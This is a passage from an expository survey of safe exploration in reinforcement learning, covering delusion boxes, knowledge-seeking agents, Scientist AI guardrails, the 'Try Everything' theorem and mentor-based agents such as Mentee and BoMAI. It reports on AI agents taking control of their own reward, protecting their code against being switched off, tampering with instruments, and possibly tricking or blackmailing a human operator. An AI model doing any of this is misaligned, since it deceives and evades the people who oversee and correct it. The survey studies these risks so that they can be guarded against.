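| A goal, judged by its observations | Fakes the observations | Probably finds a safe place first, or pursues the real goal |
| Correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence | Needs to watch for threats, but watching causes errors |
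| Knowledge | Does not rely on it | Protects its code so that it can keep learning |

Suppose the reward-seeking agent thinks the box exists with probability P and expects an average reward of r without it, out of a maximum of 1. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), so the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). Even if it expects an average reward of 0.9 without the box, it will use the box once it is about 91% sure that the box exists. It can change only its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact, so it still sees the world.

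Each step of delay halves the value the goal-seeking agent places on reaching its goal. If faking success takes 3 steps and achieving it takes 10, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Using the box this way means replacing its observations, which blinds it to the real world. The prediction-seeking agent also blinds itself, because the real world contains many things it might predict wrongly.

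The knowledge-seeking agent can't learn about the world from observations it has written itself. Whatever the box shows is consistent with every possible world that contains a box, so it can't rule out any of those worlds. If worlds with a box make up 10% of the prior weight and the true world 0.1%, the box can never raise the agent's utility above −0.10, while real observations could raise it close to −0.001. Ring and Orseau made this argument for an agent that already knows which world it is in and acts accordingly, and they expected a learning agent to behave similarly. They presented all of these results as arguments, not full proofs.

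The argument also assumes a deterministic world. If the box could produce truly random numbers, an agent that sought entropy could feed itself noise. KL-KSA would gain nothing from the noise, because its distribution would be the same in every possible world.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They considered a simplified case in which the only possible change turns the agent into a program that always does the same thing. In this case, they argued, the ideal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because it can get the maximum reward from the box as long as its code is intact. An agent that cares only about survival can stop exploring too soon. If an action once caused its code to be deleted for a step, it may never try that action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

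The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code, and Ring and Orseau say this makes it "somewhat more timorous". But survival isn't its only aim, because staying intact teaches it nothing by itself. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence because it "behaves in accordance with its design".

### Destructive experiments

A knowledge-seeking agent can behave as designed and still be unsafe. The delusion box argument shows that it would keep interacting with the real world, which is reassuring only if those interactions are harmless. A reward-seeking agent that has taken control of its own reward may leave people alone as long as they don't threaten it, but a knowledge-seeking agent always has a reason to interfere with whatever it doesn't yet understand. It also has a reason to resist being switched off, as does an active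 inference agent with no preference between outcomes.

Neither version of the objective gives any weight to people or property. The robot delayed going through the door only because it might lose 20 bits. A blast-proof robot would have no reason to wait, even with someone working inside. Strong evidence of a leak wouldn't stop it either. After five alarms in a row, the probability of a leak is 99.9% and entering would provide only another 0.01 bits, but the robot would still go in if it had nothing else to learn.

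Many experiments damage what they study. Engineers crash cars and biologists dissect animals to learn things they could not learn by watching. A knowledge-seeking agent would choose such an experiment whenever doing so would teach it the most over its lifetime, whatever or whoever the subject was.

A knowledge-seeking agent that plans far enough ahead would have some reason to preserve people, who are among the most complicated things in the world, just as it would avoid burning a library it had not read. Once it had read the library or could predict the people, it would have no reason to spare them. Even before then, it could keep people available for study without treating them well.

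Few researchers seem to have raised this objection to knowledge-seeking agents in particular. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) probably come closest. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they propose a system that selects scientific experiments by expected information gain. They accept that it would need a safeguard against choosing "dangerous or unethical experiments", and warn that an AI designing experiments might tamper with the sources of its information. They would keep the objective unchanged and add a separate check on the experiments it selects.

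### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories. The system has no goals of its own. It would propose experiments but leave people to perform or simulate them, and the results would go back into its data.

There are far too many possible experiments to score one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to generate good ones. They would use GFlowNets, a method for training a network to sample options in proportion to a score. Here the score would be based on expected information gain, and a second network would learn to estimate it from simulated examples. Each example takes three steps:

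1. The current generator proposes an experiment x.
2. The system samples a relevant theory θ from its posterior.
3. It samples an outcome y of the experiment, assuming that θ is true.

The system then calculates log( p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x) ), which measures how much better the theory predicted the outcome than the system did without knowing which theory was true. The average of this number over many examples is the expected information gain. Once the second network has learned to predict such averages, the system can train the generator without simulating many theories and outcomes for every candidate experiment.

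Sampling experiments in proportion to their information gain makes them varied, but it doesn't make them safe. If the only options were reading the sensor, which gains 0.28 bits, and entering the room, which gains 1 bit, the generator would propose entering the room 78% of the time.

A guardrail would therefore check each proposal. Bengio and colleagues would have Scientist AI consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that the proposal violates at least one of them, and reject the proposal if that probability exceeds a threshold. If a rule against endangering staff might also cover visitors, danger to visitors would count. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail would forbid entering the room until the sensor had been silent four times in a row, which lowers the probability of a leak to 0.4%. By then, entering would provide only about 0.04 bits of information.

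KL-KSA has no such check. The check resolves the objection as long as the probabilities are right, but the guardrail and the generator use the same theories. If the sensor is broken and none of the theories includes that possibility, four meaningless silences will satisfy the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold when the network's estimate is uncertain, which helps with errors the network can detect.

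Estimating information gain also weakens the protection that Ring and Orseau found. KL-KSA calculates its information gain exactly, so it gains nothing from fake observations. A generator trained on another network's estimates will favour any experiment whose information gain that network overestimates, including one that tampers with the instruments. Bengio and colleagues propose excluding such tampering from the experiments the system may consider, and having the system treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

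### What exists so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its main theoretical result since then is a safety case for the Predictor, the part of the system that answers questions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor with hidden goals that cause serious harm. They argue that such harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, and that training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers.

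The design also includes an Explainer, which suggests relevant statements for the Predictor to reason with, and a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. When the risk is small, this limits its relative increase. With natural logarithms, a threshold of 0.7 would let an answer raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, or from 50% to 67%.

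The safety case does not cover honest mistakes caused by a lack of data, yet the most informative experiments tend to be those about which the system has little data. The proof also treats the training data as fixed. In the 2025 proposal, the system helps choose the experiments that produce its next data, so repeating that cycle would need a further argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety case does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the Predictor.

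Even the Predictor is not fully specified. It depends on rewriting the training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give requirements for this step but no complete algorithm. They also propose experiments to test their assumptions.

LawZero's research page lists an overview of the design and a study of whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity, but no information-gain estimator or experiment generator. The techniques behind both tools exist separately, and scientists already use some of them in fields such as drug discovery. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and that its immediate goal was a guardrail for other companies' models. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with that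 guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

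## Why can thorough exploration destroy the agent?

A knowledge-seeking agent delays entering a suspected trap because the trap would end its learning. Most learning agents instead seek reward and explore only to find more of it. Theorists have tried to prove that these agents will eventually act as well as possible if they explore thoroughly enough. But when some mistakes are permanent, an agent that explores this thoroughly can destroy itself.

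### Two worlds with one fatal action each

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example of the problem. An agent can take action a or b, but does not know which of two worlds it is in. In one world, a earns 1 every round, while b moves the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. In the other, the roles of a and b are swapped.

If the agent's first action is a with probability p, its expected regret over T rounds is at least (1 − p) × T in the world where b is fatal and at least p × T in the world where a is fatal. These two bounds add up to T, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds. If the agent chooses by flipping a fair coin, it loses at least 500 on average over 1,000 rounds in both worlds. Measuring information does not help it choose, because either action yields exactly 1 bit when the two worlds are equally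 likely, and there is no sensor to read first.

Kosoy describes two common ways around the problem. Some theorists assume the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either return the agent to its starting point after each episode or stop counting a trap against it in later ones. Neither approach suits a spacecraft or a surgical robot that engineers cannot train reliably in simulation. Kosoy argues that the agent needs prior knowledge of the dangers, which a designer can write into the agent or a person can supply as it learns.

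### Optimal from here on

Since no agent can guarantee low regret from the start, Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a more modest goal. They compare the agent with the best policy available from its current position. Let V be the value of a policy, meaning its expected future reward with later rewards discounted, on a scale from 0 to 1. V* is the value of the best policy and h is everything that has happened so far. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class,

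V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as time goes on. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all the steps so far tends to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time.

Both definitions ignore reward the agent has already put out of reach. In a trap where every policy earns 0, the agent's value equals the best available value, so the gap is zero. An agent that always takes action a is therefore strongly optimal in both of Kosoy's worlds. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged this and thought it seemed unavoidable wherever mistakes can be permanent. The definitions are more useful when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if such an agent's expected gap tends to zero, its regret grows more slowly than time, given some conditions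 on how it discounts rewards.

The goal is still demanding when the class contains every environment that a computer program could simulate, because such an environment may change at any moment. Suppose a robot often passes a lever that has never done anything. In some environments, holding the lever down for long enough gives a large reward, but only after step 1,000, or step 1,000,000. The robot learns nothing about later steps from a failed test, so it has to keep testing forever. Leike shows that each test may have to last for the agent's whole effective horizon, the time after which the remaining rewards hardly count. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight.

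Occasional random actions are not enough for thorough exploration. Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t. It never stops exploring, averaging about 7 explorations in the first 1,000 steps and 14 in the first million. But if some feature of the environment appears only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent will explore at those steps an average of only 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2, times in its whole life. Cohen and colleagues give such rare events as the reason simple random exploration fails in general environments.

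### BayesExp and Inq

Two agents solve this problem by exploring when they expect to learn something. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) combines a Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward under the agent's beliefs, with an exploring policy. In the version Leike describes, the agent, BayesExp, calculates the most information it could expect to gain within its effective horizon. If that exceeds a threshold, it acts as a knowledge-seeking agent for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the Bayes-optimal policy and recalculates. The threshold falls slowly towards zero. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon grows slowly enough compared with its age.

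Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to yield as much information as possible in m steps. At each step, it follows a given expedition with probability

ρ = min( 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × G )

where G is the expected information gain of the expedition and η is a constant. The limit on ρ is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/36 for a three-step one. Inq makes a fresh random choice at every step, so it rarely completes a long expedition. If it committed itself in advance, the value of its policy would drop sharply again and again, and it would not be strongly optimal. With its random choices it is strongly optimal, provided its effective horizon stays bounded.

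Inq is at the door, and there is a 50% chance of a gas leak behind it. If going in takes one step, it is the most informative one-step expedition, because it yields 1 bit compared with 0.28 bits from the sensor. With η = 1, Inq goes in with probability at least 1/2.

Both agents start with a prior of finite entropy H, which again limits the total information they can expect to gain. If H is 20 bits, BayesExp can expect to run at most 200 exploration phases with an expected gain above 0.1 bits each, and at most 2,000 with an expected gain above 0.01 bits each.

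For Inq's one-step expeditions, the argument takes two steps. Inq sets out with probability ρ and then expects to gain G, so its expected gain for the step is at least ρ × G. Since ρ is at most η × G, this is at least ρ²/η. Adding up all the steps gives

Σ ρ² ≤ η × H

on average over the agent's beliefs. In the true environment the limit is higher, by a factor of 1/w if the prior gave that environment a weight of w, but it is still finite. The probability of exploring therefore tends to zero.

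However, an agent with a finite information budget can still make infinitely many expeditions. If the probability ρ of an expedition were 1/t at step t, the squares of the probabilities would add up to about 1.64, but the probabilities would add up to infinity. Exploration can therefore become rarer without ever ending, and each expedition is another chance of an accident.

### Trying everything

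Cohen and colleagues proved that persistent exploration is fatal under broad conditions. Their No Heaven assumption says that the agent can never secure near-maximum reward for the rest of time. Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed course of action would, with at least some fixed probability, cause the event within a set number of steps. If the agent's own destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find a way to destroy itself. They note that even a pen gives a person that ability. An event can be anything that shows in the agent's record of actions, observations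 and rewards, so the theorem also covers fires and injuries to people.

The proof depends on the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose a robot regularly passes the top of a staircase, and driving straight ahead for three steps has a 1% chance of destroying it. The lemma implies that the robot will do this infinitely often if it survives. Its chance of surviving 100 attempts is 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is 0.004%. With unlimited attempts, the chance of surviving is zero.

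To prove the lemma, Cohen and colleagues suppose that the agent tries something only finitely often and derive a contradiction. For the staircase, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the robot drives ahead for three steps nine times and never completes a tenth attempt.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the tenth attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate it, so it belongs to the class.
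3. The robot never completes the tenth attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments and acts the same way.
4. In the imagined environment, the best value is 1 whenever the robot is one step from completing the attempt. If the robot actually gets no more than 0.8, the gap is at least 0.2.
5. If the robot is in that position infinitely often, the gap never tends to zero and the robot is not strongly optimal.

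The last step requires the robot to keep getting within one step of completing the attempt. Cohen and colleagues establish this by showing first that the robot must take the first step infinitely often, then that it must take the first two infinitely often, and then all three.

The robot may consider the imagined environment extremely unlikely, but the guarantee has to hold in every environment in the class, however little weight the prior gives it. Leike had already observed that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap in case it contains "hidden treasure". One of the three researchers who proved the theorem remembers wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but an agent with this guarantee could not leave such a question unsettled.

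For weakly optimal agents, the result is slightly weaker. Every event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning that opportunities to cause it no longer take up a fixed share of the agent's time. A weakly optimal robot that passed the staircase once every 1,000 steps would still be doomed. If it passed only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it could ignore the staircase, because the effect of those steps on the average gap shrinks to zero.

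### An agent that knows when to stop

A Bayes-optimal agent does not have to try everything. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The familiar one always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. The chance that it gives 1 from the first step is 25%. Each reward counts for 10% less than the one before.

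If the agent always takes the familiar action, its value is 0.5. Suppose it tries the other action once, at the first step. With probability 25%, it gets 1 forever. Otherwise it gets nothing at that step and 0.5 from then on, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The total is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

so exploring is better than never exploring.

Now suppose the agent tries the unfamiliar action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that it will never pay rises to 102/103. Even if the agent could be sure of finding any reward that did come, trying again would be worth at most

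(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 = 0.455

which is less than 0.5. The familiar action teaches the agent nothing about the other one, so its beliefs stay the same and it never explores again. By the same calculation, a single failure at step 9 or later is enough to end exploration.

If the action starts to give reward at step 1,000, the agent misses out on 0.5 reward per step forever, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Leike describes Orseau's general proof that no Bayes-optimal agent is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". Given their theorems, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to decide that more exploration is not worth the risk.

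However, the agent's caution is only as good as its prior. Leike constructed a "dogmatic prior" that gives most of its weight to environments where any departure from one fixed policy leads to zero reward forever. If those environments have 99% of the weight, the agent expects at most 0.01 from departing, so it keeps to the fixed policy as long as it expects more than that from staying. Because it never departs, it never sees evidence against this belief. In a task of predicting binary digits, such an agent could be right only a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. The fixed policy could just as easily be harmful.

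### How soon, and for which agents?

The theorems concern what happens in unlimited time and do not show how soon disaster is likely. Suppose an agent drives towards the staircase with probability 1/t at step t, and each drive has a 1% chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving the first million steps is about 87%, and that chance would fall to a half only after roughly 10³⁰ steps. An agent in one of Kosoy's worlds, by contrast, may be lost on its first move. The theorems apply to both agents, although the danger is negligible for the first and immediate for the second.

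They also assume that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. If the designer excluded environments in which driving down a staircase leads to endless reward, step 2 of the proof would fail. But the designer would have to know which environments to exclude. Kosoy's example has only two possible worlds and is still unsolvable without further knowledge.

No program can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter proved this for deterministic agents by using an environment that runs the agent's program, predicts its next action and rewards only a different one. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* notes that a simple change extends the proof to random policies. The theorem about strongly optimal agents therefore describes an ideal that engineers can only approximate, and an approximation might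 stop exploring early enough to survive.

The word "incapacitated" also covers some harmless outcomes. If someone put a gate across the staircase, and the robot had no other way to destroy itself, its destruction would become inaccessible and the theorem would hold without any damage. The gate is a sensible precaution for a robot that only carries parcels, but Cohen and colleagues have more general agents in mind. The result is bleakest for those agents because they could not lose every means of self-destruction without also losing much of their ability to act.

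I think the theorems are a strong reason not to design agents for asymptotic optimality where accidents are permanent, but they do not predict how long any particular machine will last.

### Why avoiding suspected traps is not enough

BayesExp and Inq explore like KL-KSA, the knowledge-seeking agent that Orseau and colleagues showed avoids inescapable traps. They lack its protection, partly because it depends on planning far enough ahead. On a one-step expedition, Inq ignores everything after that step, so it can enter the room with the possible leak even if it still has 20 bits to learn elsewhere. On a longer expedition, it would leave that room until later, but Inq follows short expeditions more readily than long ones. While exploring, both agents choose actions only for information, so low reward does not deter them.

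Planning further ahead would only postpone the danger, since even KL-KSA enters a suspected trap once it has nothing else to learn. The conflict would also remain, because the "Try Everything" lemma follows from the guarantee of strong asymptotic optimality alone, however an agent chooses when to explore. If an agent kept returning to the staircase and always refused to drive down it, there would be a computable environment in which refusing made it miss the maximum reward forever, so it would no longer be strongly asymptotically optimal.

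## Can a mentor do the dangerous exploring?

An agent that has to try everything will eventually try something fatal. It can avoid this if a mentor (a trusted person or program) explores in its place. The mentor takes over for one or more steps, and the agent watches what the mentor does and what happens next. A pilot could do this for a learning autopilot, and a surgeon for a surgical robot.

An agent that always deferred to its mentor would do exactly as well as the mentor but never better, and it would take up all of the mentor's time. The designer therefore needs a rule for when the agent should ask, and what anyone can prove about the agent depends on that rule.

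### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues, who proved that asymptotically optimal agents destroy or incapacitate themselves, proposed an agent called Mentee as an alternative. Mentee is more likely to defer the more it expects to learn. It keeps two separate posteriors, one over environments ν and one over the policies π that the mentor might be following:

w(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) × (probability of all observations and rewards so far, according to ν)

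w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × (probability of all the mentor's actions so far, according to π)

Mentee updates its beliefs about the environment at every step, but learns about the mentor only when it defers. It multiplies the two posteriors to get a joint weight w(ν, π). The information gain from a period of deferring to the mentor is the KL divergence from the old joint weights to the new ones. Before deferring, Mentee averages this gain over everything the mentor might do and what might follow.

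Suppose the robot at the door thinks there is a 50% chance of a leak. It also thinks its mentor is equally likely to be someone who always goes in or someone who always takes the detour. Deferring once would reveal which kind of mentor it has, giving it 1 bit of information. Half the time the mentor would go in, and the robot would also learn whether there is a leak, gaining another bit. The expected information gain is 1.5 bits.

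The probability of deferring combines lessons of every length m:

β = Σ Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min( 1, η × G(m, k)/m )

The sums run over all m and over k from 0 to m − 1. G(m, k) is the expected gain from m steps with the mentor, as Mentee calculated it k steps ago, and η is a constant that the designer chooses. The fractions add up to 1, so β is a probability. Because β includes gains calculated at earlier steps, a promising m-step lesson keeps the probability of deferring higher for m steps in a row, which gives Mentee some chance of completing the lesson. If η is 0.1, the one-step lesson at the door adds 1/2 × 0.15 = 0.075 to the probability of deferring.

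If the mentor takes the detour, the robot knows that this mentor always will. It would learn nothing by deferring again at the door, even though it still doesn't know whether there is a leak. Mentee can therefore stop deferring while parts of the world remain unexplored, which an asymptotically optimal agent cannot do.

### Why deferral fades

Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor tends to zero. The proof assumes that Mentee's priors give some weight to the true environment and the mentor's true policy, that both priors have finite entropy, and that Mentee's effective horizon stays bounded. The argument is similar to the one for Inq's expeditions. If the term for m-step lessons kept exceeding some number ε, Mentee would complete such a lesson with probability at least ε^m each time. Its total expected gain would then be infinite, but that total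 cannot exceed the entropy of the two priors.

The resulting limit can be very loose. Suppose the priors have 20 bits of entropy, η is 0.1, and the true combination of environment and mentor starts with a weight of 1%. The term for one-step lessons then exceeds 10% at no more than 10,000 steps on average. For three-step lessons, each term can stay above 1% for about 560 million steps, because Mentee rarely completes a lesson of that length.

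Mentee's reward also reaches the mentor's level. Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what would happen if the mentor took over. It can also predict the results of its own policy, because it observes them constantly. When it acts alone, it follows the policy with the highest predicted reward, so it never chooses one that it predicts will do worse than the mentor's. As both predictions become accurate, its true expected reward must come to match or exceed the mentor's.

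Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee compares policies only from wherever Mentee is, so it still holds if Mentee has already destroyed itself. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that Mentee may still reach a fatal state while acting alone.

### A maze with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in AIXIjs, the program Aslanides built for comparing such agents. They used a 10 × 10 maze in which each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap, and a trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 75%. The mentor used the traps' locations to avoid them, but otherwise moved at random. All the agents used an approximate planner with a horizon of six steps.

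Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor. It also earned more than Inq, BayesExp and a version of Thompson sampling, which explore for themselves and kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps, with a spread of 2.5 percentage points. Its deferral rate fell slowly, and it was also slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

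The fall may have been slow partly because there was so much to learn about the mentor. Mentee allowed for any mixture of directions in each cell, which gave 15¹⁰⁰ possible policies and 391 bits of initial uncertainty, although the mentor's random wandering did little to help find reward.

The test also favoured Mentee. The agents' prior gave every unvisited cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap, slightly above the true rate. Since a trap carried a penalty of −30 forever, an agent maximising expected reward had good reason to avoid cells it had not seen the mentor cross. The experiment shows that Mentee can avoid traps it already suspects, but does not test whether it avoids traps it considers unlikely.

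### A boxed agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, used an earlier version of the same device to address a different danger, that a very capable reward-seeking agent could try to take control of its own reward and of anyone who might interfere. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all the remaining rewards in that episode are zero.

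BoMAI maximises reward only for the current episode. Nothing it arranges outside the room can affect that reward, because the operator cannot leave until the episode is over. At the start of each episode, it hands all the choices to a separate human mentor with probability

p = min( 1, η × IG )

where IG is the expected information gain about the environment and the mentor together. The squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so deferral fades, and BoMAI's reward comes to match or exceed the mentor's.

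For BoMAI to be unambitious, it also has to believe that the outside world is irrelevant to its reward. If it instead believed that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, it might trick the operator into having someone alter that memory later. This belief fits the data as well as the truth does if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore give each model a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model uses during an episode and β is now a penalty factor below 1. They expect a model that tracks the outside world during the episode to need extra cells. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of about 1,000.

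They proved that, with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI will probably end up using only models that give it no reason to influence the outside world. The proof assumes that the true model is in the prior, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that information cannot leave the room. It also relies on the "Space Requirements Assumption", that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the true one. As evidence for this last assumption, they report a finding that is only loosely related to it. Among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory.

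The guarantee covers only BoMAI's eventual behaviour, and the BoMAI paper offers informal arguments for the period before that. The paper also considers whether BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside the room. It concludes that this is not extremely dangerous, because BoMAI could act outside only through the operator, who could choose to do nothing after leaving.

### Asking before an action that might be a trap

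The expected information gain from deferring does not depend on how dangerous the agent's next action is. Kosoy's delegative agent instead asks when it cannot rule out that its next action is a trap. It has a finite list of N hypotheses, each of which pairs an MDP with a policy for the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. The mentor must be "ε-sane", which means never taking an action that destroys long-term value and taking a best long-term action with a probability above ε in every state. The agent works in intervals of fixed length:

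1. At the start of an interval, it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and plans to follow the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, it checks every surviving hypothesis. If any of them gives the mentor zero probability of taking that action in that state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates its beliefs on the new state and, if it delegated, on what the mentor did.
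4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If that removes the hypothesis it drew, it takes only actions that pass the check until the interval ends, and delegates if there are none.

This solves Kosoy's example of two worlds, each with a different fatal action. An agent that wants to take action a knows that the mentor would never take it in the world where it is fatal. So the agent delegates, sees the mentor take action a, rules out that world and acts alone from then on. Without this one delegation, the agent would have an expected loss of at least half the total reward in one of the worlds.

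Kosoy uses information gain to limit the number of delegations, though not to trigger them. The agent delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so watching the mentor must be informative. With ε at 10% and a threshold of η, each delegation yields at least 0.038 × η nats on average, and an agent with N hypotheses can gain at most ln N nats in total. For ten hypotheses and an η of 0.1%, that allows about 61,000 delegations.

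The agent can enter a trap only if it has discarded the true hypothesis. Averaged over the hypotheses, the chance of that is at most η × (N − 1), or 0.9% in this example. Raising the threshold η to 1% would lower the upper bound on delegations to about 6,100 but raise the upper bound on this chance to 9%.

With the best choice of settings, average regret per round falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the planning horizon, and the number of delegations grows in proportion to it. If the horizon is 10,000 times as long, regret per round falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises tenfold. Kosoy measures regret against the best policy followed from the start, so an agent that destroyed itself early would have high regret. The guarantee is much stronger than Mentee's, but it covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to choose the horizon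 in advance.

### Planning for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, wanted similar protection in environments where the same state may never recur. Their agent collects its most probable world models until their combined posterior probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best. If the prior probability of a leak is 10%, a robot with β = 0.95 would include the leak in its plans and take the detour. One silent sensor reading lowers that probability to 2.7%, so the robot drops the leak model and goes in. A robot with β = 0.99 would need two silent readings.

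To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero, so a very pessimistic agent may defer constantly at first. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's reward eventually reaches the mentor's level and that the probability of deferring tends to zero, but they did not bound how long either takes.

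Their main safety result concerns any event E that has not happened before, such as a fire. The agent will never be the first to cause it, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true environment, and c relates w to the weight of an imaginary environment that is identical until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two environments, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent accounts for both when planning and avoids E. The proof that asymptotically optimal agents must try everything uses the opposite construction, in which an untried action leads to maximum reward forever.

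The designer does not have to describe E to the agent. But if w is 1% and c is 1 in 1,000, β must be 99.99999% for a failure probability of 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time before the agent takes over, which should raise the weight of the true environment.

Pessimism does not make the agent imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

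### Asking in unfamiliar states

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) replaced beliefs about environments with a measure of similarity between states. Their agent can face infinitely many states, each a point in n-dimensional space. They assume that what the mentor does in one state works almost as well in a nearby state. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually suit a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

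The agent learns to predict the mentor's action by asking at random moments. It also keeps a record of states where it asked because they were unfamiliar. If it has no record of the mentor taking the predicted action within a distance ε of the current state, it asks and takes the mentor's action. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.

Suppose the state has one dimension and the agent runs for a million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it asks the mentor at about 31,600 random steps, which limits its wrong predictions to about 32. It sets ε to 0.001, so each wrong action is one that the mentor took in a state at most 0.001 away. If a distance of 1 could change the chance of catastrophe by 100 percentage points, each mistake adds at most 0.1 points, and all the mistakes together add about 3. After a catastrophe the agent may lose all its remaining reward, so its regret is at most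 about 31,600, or roughly 3% of a million.

In general, both regret and the number of questions grow as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps. Since this exponent is below 1, the average regret and the rate of asking both tend to zero. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor starting from the same initial state, so a robot that wrecked itself could not excuse its later failures. As far as they knew, no one had proved such a result for infinite state spaces with irreversible mistakes.

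The rate falls very slowly when there are many dimensions. By the same rough calculation, over a million steps the agent would ask 3% of the time in one dimension, 10% in two and 53% in ten. Reaching 1% in ten dimensions would take 10⁴⁴ steps.

### How the five designs compare

| Agent | Asks the mentor | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | At random, more often when it expects to learn more | Its priors include the true environment and mentor; the mentor explores safely | Eventually earns at least what the mentor would from the same position; deferral fades | Intractable in general, but an approximation works in a small maze |
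| BoMAI | The same way, for whole episodes | As for Mentee, plus a sealed room, a computer nobody has tampered with and the memory assumption | Eventually matches the mentor and probably has no reason to influence the outside world | Intractable |
| Kosoy's agent | When a surviving hypothesis says the mentor would never take the action | A finite list of MDPs includes the truth; the mentor avoids all traps and sometimes acts optimally | Low regret against the best policy, with few delegations | Feasible for a short list of hypotheses |
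| Pessimistic agent | When the mentor might do better than its worst case, or its worst case is zero | Its priors include the truth; real rewards stay above a positive minimum | Eventually matches the mentor; probably never the first to cause a given event | Intractable except with very simple models |
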